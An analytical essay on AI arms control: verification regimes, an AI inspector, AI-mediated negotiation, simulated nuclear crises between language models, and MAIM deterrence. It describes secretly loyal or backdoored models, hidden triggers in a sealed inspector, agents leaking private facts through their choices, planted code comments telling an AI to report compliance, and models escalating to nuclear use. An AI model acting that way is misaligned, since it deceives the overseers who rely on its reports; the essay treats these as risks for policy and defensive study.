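
The AI Futures Project also wants open research because it would make AI harder for a small group to control. A company or government can train a model to be secretly loyal to it. If outsiders could examine each step of the training, they would have a good chance of finding evidence of this. Published algorithms would also help companies in other countries catch up, and customers could leave a provider they distrusted.

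In the discussion of *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal*, one reader argued that the governments running Plan A would always prefer a version that kept the controls and dropped the protections for everyone else. Another replied that several governments sharing power would still be much better than one dictator. That is true, but the public would still depend on Washington and Beijing to keep the databases open, and the two governments could agree to close them.

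The leading country would lose the most from openness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 12 months ahead of China, six because of better algorithms and six because of more chips. Suppose also that leaking a given share of the algorithms removes the same share of the algorithmic lead. Based on the table's estimates, the American lead would shrink to about 8.0 months under total transparency, 9.2 under filtered transparency and 11.2 under algorithmic security.

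By these estimates, publishing everything would set the leader back three months compared with extreme secrecy, but only a little over one month compared with a guarded laboratory whose researchers go home at night. This supports the argument that much of the secrecy is already an illusion. But the estimates don't specify how quickly the algorithms would leak, and in a race measured in months, a secret that takes a year to leak may be very valuable.

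Planned Obsolescence concedes that total transparency would nearly wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and erase much of the United States' lead. The essay expects governments to settle for outside auditing. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch. It adds that companies required to publish their results might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A government also could not undo the publication of an algorithm if it came to regret it.

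### Who has inspected whom

Past treaties suggest the kinds of inspector that states will accept. In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists, researchers and students spent two days using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. One team's paper, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Some were party-run, meaning that the states inspected each other. In others, the treaty gave the work to a new or existing body.

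| | All mechanisms | Party-run | Treaty body or delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between two parties | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Agreements among more than two | 38 | 20 | 18 (10 treaty body, 8 delegated) |

When two rivals have negotiated agreements with each other, they have almost always done their own inspecting. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how this worked under the 1987 missile treaty. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

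The figure of 58 out of 61 is less decisive than it looks, because many of the mechanisms come from a few similar treaties between Washington and Moscow, and because it shows what states agreed to, not what worked. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to score each agreement from 0 to 100 on how demanding its checks were. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, at 54 to 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification system, scored 19. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics often explains the strength of the checks better than the danger of the weapon does. They expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access to models and training data.

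The fourth-highest score, 49, went to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA policed. So an international body can carry out intrusive inspections. But the United States and the other powers that negotiated the deal did not open their own nuclear sites in return, whereas an AI treaty between equals would require them to accept inspections too.

Treaties have often relied on institutions to investigate when one state suspects another of a breach. A neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for these investigations, known as challenge inspections. Such mechanisms made up 9 of the 21 that institutions ran, compared with 4 of the 78 that states ran themselves. These figures count rights written into treaties, not inspections that took place.

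### A neutral world inspectorate

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a worldwide AI treaty would need a new inspectorate from the start. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to agreements of different sizes. Two countries can inspect each other, but doing the same among a hundred countries would require arrangements between 4,950 pairs.

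The inspectorate proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would work in three layers. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit important sites, and would visit others when the data looked odd or a member asked. Certain anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The researchers want this last rule because states have tended not to demand inspections of a violator with a powerful patron.

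Automatic triggers would spare small countries from accusing China or the United States, but governments would then argue over what the trigger should be. If a monitor raised one false alarm every few hours on each chip, as in the current experiments, it would trigger inspections everywhere. If negotiators set the threshold high enough to avoid that, a careful cheater might stay below it. Either great power could also refuse to let inspectors in.

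The inspectorate would also need intelligence gathered by national governments. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and similar monitoring, all from bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would include such protection in a global treaty. Baker and colleagues warn against letting an international agency do its own spying, because this would expose states to a new intelligence threat. A neutral inspectorate would therefore depend partly on evidence from the countries with the best intelligence services, which are also the countries it would most need to judge.

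An article in War on the Rocks suggests a more modest system, in which laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare a narrow selection of these records with chip inventories, and could request limited access to a site if they didn't match. This looks like a realistic next step for two rivals that have begun with their own inspectors. But it falls short of what the essay *Who Watches the Watchers* calls for. The essay argues that monitoring distributes power and that institutions for a shared danger cannot belong to two countries. Other governments may well agree, especially if they have to admit inspectors but have no say over what the inspectors look for.

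Any international inspectorate would also struggle to find and keep staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, so the companies being inspected could hire away the best inspectors. The chemical weapons organisation also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it already loses expertise. Its procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes enough every 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to keep relearning their jobs.

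## Using AI as inspector, analyst and mediator

An AI inspector would examine evidence of compliance and report a narrow finding. It could read far more than human inspectors, who remember what they have read and may later work for the companies they inspect. Its operators could erase it after the inspection. It would need less trust than a single superintelligent overseer because it could not act on its own verdict. If it wrongly reported a breach, people in both governments could still reject the finding. AI could also search satellite images and trade records, look for loopholes in a draft treaty, or carry offers between negotiators. The best-documented design for an AI inspector so far is for inspecting nuclear warheads rather than AI laboratories.

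### Telling warheads from decoys

Arms control between Washington and Moscow has mostly limited missiles and bombers, partly because it is hard to examine a warhead without learning how it was built. Inspectors could compare it with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as real. But they may doubt that the template is genuine, and they can use it to confirm only warheads of the same design. They could also use an information barrier, an automated system that takes sensitive measurements and displays only yes or no, but each side worries about a back door in the electronics.

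*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) proposes replacing the template with a neural network. The team, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, based its scheme on an interactive zero-knowledge protocol, in which a prover faces random challenges that it can pass reliably only if its claim is true. The team illustrates this with a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a locked door. The prover enters by either branch, out of the verifier's sight, and the verifier then calls out which branch to come back by. A prover who knows the password to the door can always obey, without revealing the password to the verifier. One who doesn't know it will be on the right side half the time, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536.

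An inspection would work like this:

1. The host country declares its nuclear material. Both sides simulate real and fake warhead components, train the network on the results and seal the software.
2. The host secretly arranges polythene rods in a screen 10 centimetres thick, filling 60 per cent of its 400 holes.
3. The inspectors start a neutron source on the other side of the component. Its neutrons split uranium-235 atoms, which release faster neutrons.
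4. Many of these scatter in the screen before they reach a grid of 1,024 detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles and contain no electronics.
5. The inspectors feed the counts into the network, which labels the component real or fake. They can repeat the test with a new arrangement of rods.

In simulations without the screen, the detector readings clearly showed a round object. With the screen, the pattern changed with every arrangement of rods and no longer matched the component's shape. Every screen had the same share of its holes filled, so the strength of the signal still depended on the amount of uranium-235, and the network could learn from that relationship.

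All the tests were computer simulations. One warhead was a simplified public design with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. For the fakes, the team cut the uranium's enrichment from 96.3 to 49 per cent or removed 4 kilograms of the uranium. Lyu and colleagues report that the network could tell real from fake, but they give no error rate. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* mentions millions of simulated components and extremely high accuracy, but the research paper gives no figures for either. The team could not publish some of the designs it used, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work.

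The network checks only whether there is enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. Loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead pass as real, which the team presents as evidence that the test ignores secret design details. But a country could then hand over loose uranium for destruction and keep the warhead. It would still lose the material for a bomb, but the treaty's count of warheads would be wrong. The simulations also don't cover plutonium, which many warheads contain.

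The odds from the tunnel do not apply to warheads either. A cheat in the tunnel has to guess again each round, whereas a decoy that exploits a blind spot in the network might pass every time. Secrecy is also uncertain, because the inspectors see the detector counts. With readings from many random screens, they might average out the scrambling and recover something of the shape. The paper shows examples of scrambled patterns but doesn't prove that such recovery is impossible.

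According to The Star, the project had finished training and testing the system on sensitive data, but had yet to convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets or to persuade other countries to use it.

American researchers have built a physical device that does a similar job without AI. It is described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), and uses about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to examine, so that no one has to trust a rival's digital chips. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The device counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed intervals and discards the rest. In laboratory measurements it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The team has not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply and the cables.

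A device made of 500 parts that anyone can test may be better than a neural network for a narrow question, such as whether a box contains enough uranium. The case for AI is stronger when the evidence is thousands of pages of code and messages that somebody has to understand.

### An inspector that forgets

Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI could do a large amount of work on sensitive data and release only a final result that reveals nothing sensitive. In late 2024 they rated this moderately feasible within one to four years. For example, suppose a treaty forbids AI systems from starting training runs by themselves. Technicians from both countries load an AI inspector onto a sealed computer inside a Chinese laboratory, and the inspector reads a month of code, logs and messages. It then displays "compliant" or "not compliant", and the technicians destroy the computer's memory.

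The idea of useful forgetting comes from economics. A buyer cannot judge an invention without seeing it, but after seeing it may no longer need to pay for it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which AI agents inspect information for sale and forget whatever they don't buy. Letting them inspect first led to better results. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to private medical information, which people might share more readily with a system that could not retain it.

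The forgetting has to be real, however. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a computer agent could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, would put the buyer's and seller's agents inside secure hardware that deletes the whole session if they reach no deal. Because such hardware sometimes fails, they would split the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty *C*, the secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

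*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*] ÷ (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With *p* = 0.5, one provider can protect a secret worth up to *C*, while three can protect one worth 21*C*. This result is encouraging for companies that fear fines, but a government that expects an AI secret to bring a decisive lead may not fear any penalty. It could also order every provider on its territory to cooperate. The providers would therefore have to be in different countries, including some that neither great power controls.

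Both sides would have to verify four things about a sealed inspector.

| | What the prover fears | What the verifier fears | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hidden habit of making false accusations | A hidden trigger that makes it pass a violator | Both sides test copies in advance and record the file's hash |
| Instructions | Questions that go beyond the treaty | Wording too narrow to cover the breach | The treaty fixes the text, and both sides record its hash |
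| Inputs | Access to unrelated secrets | Missing or forged files | Compare the files with records of chip use, power and network traffic |
| Output channel | Secrets hidden in the answer or its timing | Someone changes the verdict on its way out | One answer, at a fixed time, on a display both can see |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed hashing the software of weapons systems after an inspection. If the same method were applied to a sealed AI inspector, a matching hash would show that it was the model both sides had tested, but not that it was honest.

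A narrow output channel reduces this problem for the prover. A model that can give only one yes-or-no answer before its destruction cannot leak a chip design, so a laboratory might even let its rival supply the model. But the model could use its one answer to report something else, such as whether the laboratory had made a particular discovery.

The inspector's output must also carry no more information than it appears to. *AgentTell* (2026) examined AI agents that browse websites for users. In 1,383 sessions, the agents wrote in their notes that they would keep a fact private, but in 784 of those sessions they revealed it through their choices, for example by opening the help page for the user's own subscription. A sealed inspector could likewise leak information through its choice of which extra files to request. If its verdict could appear at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, the timing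 alone could carry ten bits.

The verifier depends more heavily on its inputs, because the prover supplies them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an automated inspector may pass a violator if it is missing relevant facts. The files could also contain an attack, such as a code comment telling any AI that reads it to report compliance. Scher and Thiergart think models would need to resist such manipulation much better before anyone used them for verification. They add that models capable enough for some inspections may not be trustworthy.

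Software deletion is not enough to protect a secret of this kind. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that complete deletion in commercial AI agents greatly reduced the personal information that testers could recover but did not always eliminate it. Physically destroying the memory would be safer, but it would also destroy any explanation of the verdict, which is a problem if the laboratory disputes it. Weekly reviews of 20 honest laboratories, with a false accusation in 1 per cent of reviews, would produce about ten false accusations a year. The laboratory would therefore have to keep the original files under seal so that a different AI or a human team could re-examine them.

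Fujimoto and Benz (2026) object in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements that each side's experts can check against objective standards. Two physicists can repeat a neutron count, but experts have no equally accepted way to confirm why a model classified a laboratory as compliant or non-compliant. A finding of non-compliance might justify sending human inspectors, but it would be weak grounds for sanctions.

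The laboratory might also use AI to decide what to reveal. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten models as sellers of an invention in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much the sellers disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the seller's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.30 |
| They were secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
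| They were secure, and a check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| They were supposed to be secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. A successful check hardly changed average disclosure, with seven models disclosing more and three disclosing less. So valid proof that an inspector was sealed might not persuade an AI system to share the files, but a faked failure would probably make it withhold them. The experiment gave the models the check results as text and did not run the models in secure hardware, so it measures only how they react to evidence.

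### Searching records and testing a draft

An AI analyst requires less trust than an AI inspector because each government can run its own analyst on data it already has. The analyst could search satellite images for data centres, and compare customs records, company registrations and memory-chip sales to look for diverted AI chips.

When violations are rare, most of the alerts from AI inspection software can be false. Suppose 100 of a million shipments contain smuggled chips, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of honest shipments. It would flag 90 smuggled shipments and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. The alerts would still help customs officers decide where to look, but they would be a poor basis for accusing another government. Before making an accusation, analysts would have to show the underlying records, which the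 other side could check without trusting the software.

AI could also help draft treaties. Each side could ask its own model to find ways around a proposed limit, then bring the loopholes to the negotiators. For instance, if the draft counted only training runs at a single site, a model might suggest splitting a run across ten sites. There is little direct evidence of how well AI does this, but people on both sides can read a proposed clause and reject it. The risk is greater when officials ask a model what to do in a crisis.

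### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

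| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

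Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all, partly because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to the edge of all-out war. A state that discovers a rival's breakout faces this kind of deadline. If its officials had tested an AI adviser only in slow-moving crises, the adviser might give them very different advice in this one.

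The study included only twenty-one games, and because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. The scenarios may also have encouraged boldness; in one, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Newer models have since replaced all three that played. But the result fits earlier work. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, and Payne cites another in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

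### GT-HarmBench

A much larger test, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. It uses 1,535 short scenarios based on entries in a public database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. Each of 15 models played both sides, and the two choices produced the largest combined benefit 61 per cent of the time.

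| Game | Difficulty | Scenarios | Best joint outcome, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by cheating | 490 | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Chicken | Disaster if neither gives way | 379 | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best but risky alone | 317 | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% | 50% and 92% |
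| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 141 | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| No conflict | None, included as a check | 28 | 100% | 96% and 100% |

The models differed most in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and an AI race may be either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual restraint in 98 per cent of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of stag hunts, where mutual restraint should be easier.

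Small changes in presentation also altered the results. When the team added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When it removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A defence ministry that gives its AI adviser a table of payoffs may therefore get more aggressive advice than a foreign ministry that describes the same crisis in words.

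A high score does not by itself make a model a good adviser. Cobben and colleagues measured the combined benefit to both sides, but a government also has to consider what happens if its rival cheats. If Beijing knew that Washington's adviser nearly always recommended restraint, it could exploit that restraint, much as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the crisis games without deadlines.

### Mediators and advisers

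Cobben and colleagues also tested five ways to improve cooperation, using six of the models. The most effective was telling both players that a trusted third party had privately recommended an action to each, which raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. Binding contracts raised that share by only three points overall and made outcomes worse in chicken, where models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way. The share of chicken games ending in disaster rose from 6 to 38 per cent with binding contracts and to 26 per cent with non-binding messages.

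The mediator result is striking, but the players were AI models, not people, and the prompt simply stated that the mediator was trustworthy. Rival governments would have to be convinced of that.

The two countries might not need to trust a mediator as much if its task were narrower. Suppose the United States would let China keep up to 60,000 uninspected military chips, and China would settle for 50,000. Neither wants to reveal its limit first. Each could enter its figure into a sealed system that reported only whether a deal was possible and then erased both numbers. Either side could still overstate its demands to seek better terms, and the system might then report that no deal was possible when one was.

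Confidentiality does not guarantee cooperation either. Bottazzi and Park describe a trial with the board game Diplomacy in which AI players negotiated with or without a promise that the system would delete failed talks. The researchers expected the promise to produce more alliances, but players who received it exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. The researchers suspect that the models did not properly take the promised secrecy into account.

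For now, AI seems better suited to widening officials' options than to choosing between them. No model in the crisis games offered a concession, so officials should ask specifically for the best concession available and what it might achieve. They should also put the same question to several models, with and without a deadline and with and without numbers, to see whether the advice depends on the wording.

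Forecasts need similar care. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that same turn.

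## Deterring and answering a breach

When inspectors report a breach, the states that signed the agreement have to answer it themselves, because no world authority will. They could demand more access, cut off trade, resume the AI race or attack the offending project. Some analysts think the threat of attack could restrain the great powers even without a treaty.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

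In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence fears that the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The government would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed, and a rival that expects this has less reason to start one.

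*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are also fairly easy targets. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM's threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying, then secretly sabotages training runs, then moves to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop before anyone uses physical force.

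To keep this stable, the two governments would discuss which activities might provoke an attack and how each would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and add inspections as trust allowed. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily, because a project that will soon be impossible to disable gives the other side a reason to strike now.

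Under MAIM, states threaten to act against an AI project before it produces a dangerous system, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back either way.

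### What a rival can see

A state has to notice a bid for superintelligence before it can stop one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms also matter and are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American equivalents. Many laboratories spread their work over several sites, and a rival could put out false information to look further behind than it is. The spying that MAIM depends on could also help a state steal the technology and speed up its own project.

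If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also fail to notice a new model design until it was too late.

High stakes make false alarms more dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *H* the harm avoided and *C* the expected harm from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if *psH* > *C*. With invented values of *H* = 1,000, *s* = 0.5 and *C* = 100, a government would attack once *p* passed 0.2, even though the project was probably harmless. For a quiet cyberattack with *C* = 10, the threshold would fall to 0.02. The ladder therefore makes mistaken attacks less destructive but probably more frequent.

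Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, because frightened states would act early or by mistake. They add that MAIM at least proposes ways for states to learn more about each other. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a less convincing reason to expect stability, because MAIM would then need much of the same verification as a treaty.

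MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan is circular. The threat of attack is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten the rival's other assets until the rival opened its laboratories, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

### A line that laboratories can approach slowly

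Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A rival could also get there by automating a little more of the work each month, with no single step seeming to justify an attack. AI agents already do much of the programming at AI companies, so the line would have to separate two stages of automation that look much alike from outside. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack, by contrast, is a clear red line.

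Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the similar example of Russian pilots near NATO countries, who are careful even though they don't know exactly what would get them shot down.

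These examples show that vague threats can work. But a pilot can turn back and a hacker can leave the grid alone, whereas an AI company gets closer to the line by doing its ordinary work well and may not know how close it is. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing talks and, if those fail, small attacks to show the rival that it has gone too far. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it would bring MAIM close to MIRI's own proposal for a halt.

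### Delay, punishment and war

Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined project. Developers track a training run closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but never stopped either.

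A delay may not deter a state that thinks success would bring world dominance. Suppose the state values success at 100 and would lose 10 if its project were wrecked. It gains on average by trying unless sabotage works more than 91 per cent of the time. If the rival also threatens punishment that raises the loss from failure to 100, sabotage has to work only half the time. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from blocking AI projects towards punishing whole countries, which is much more likely to start a war.

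Three RAND analysts argued in 2025 that stopping voluntarily is about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses its AI programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the project. A state that expects sabotage may choose less alarming methods, or spend money on defences that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends.

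One of the three, Michael Mazarr, has since restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Each side, he says, would study the other with something close to paranoia, producing what the RAND analysts called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate.

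Hendrycks and Khoja regard seeking total dominance through superintelligence as coercion, and threatening to prevent it as self-defence. Each government could believe that the other is seeking dominance and that its own threats are defensive, which is part of the danger.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for a case in which the United States leads. The first estimate is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that a government shouldn't count on sabotage to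 restrain its rival.

Mazarr would have the two countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and then make those projects harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is wrong, well-defended data centres would protect the project that most needed to be stopped. Dispersing chips would also make them harder for treaty inspectors to count.

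### The Suicide Region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a large shared disaster might not frighten both sides in a race for AGI into waiting.

In Tan's model, two states are ready to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it and *π* the chance that it does what its makers want. If it doesn't, both states lose *D*. Assume the loser of the race gets nothing.

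- Deploying is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels out. A state therefore does better to deploy whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ *π*, however large *D* is.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits is safe as long as its rival also waits, so waiting has a payoff of zero. If *π* is now the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, striking is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*. This threshold rises with *D*, so the worse a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is.

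The same formula gives the value at which deploying AGI would break even. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If *D* rises to 1,000, only the upper end changes, to 262.5.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which two states choose before the race begins whether to speed up, so fear of disaster can still lead both to hold back. In Tan's model the race is already under way. A small extension connects the two models. Let *w* be the chance that the rival deploys if you wait, and assume that nothing happens if it doesn't. The threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *π*)*D*)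 ÷ *π*.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Threshold when *D* = 100 | Threshold when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (Tan's AGI race) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90 per cent | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 per cent (nuclear standoff) | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. A treaty or a credible threat of sabotage could create that chance. Tan's model includes neither, so it describes a race that nobody can interrupt and doesn't show that deterrence must fail.

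Tan also assumes that disaster is equally likely whichever state deploys. If a state instead believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, its threshold at *D* = 100 falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Fear of disaster would then lead it to race sooner. A state that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to wait.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the value would raise it to 62.5, the point at which the two countries together stop expecting a loss. But the winner would have to keep that promise when nobody could force it to. Tan recommends pairing such a guarantee with verification, because monitoring alone could make the end of a race more dangerous. A state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its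 own.

### Penalties short of force

A treaty would let states begin with responses that are easier to reverse than an attack.

| Response | What the violator loses | What it costs the state that responds | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Some secrecy | Little, unless it has to open its own sites too | Unexplained chip use or a missing shipment |
| Trade penalties | Chips, equipment and markets | Lost exports and quarrels with allies | A confirmed breach that is not yet dangerous |
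| Resumed development | Its rival's restraint | The safety the treaty provided | A breach that the violator refuses to end |
| Disabling or destroying compute | The project, and perhaps much of its AI industry | Possible war, or the loss of its own data centres | An imminent bid for superintelligence |

Better detection allows milder penalties. Suppose a country that cheats gains *G* if undetected and loses *P* if caught, with probability *q* of being caught. On average, it loses by cheating if *qP* > (1 − *q*)*G*. The penalty therefore has to exceed only a quarter of the gain when *q* is 0.8, but four times the gain when *q* is 0.2. If the gain is a decisive lead over every other country, no tariff is likely to be large enough, so trade penalties suit small or early breaches.

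The first response to a suspected breach should usually be closer inspection, because many alarms will be false and an inspection lets an honest state clear itself. If a great power used its veto under MIRI's draft treaty to block an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering to decide whether to impose penalties.

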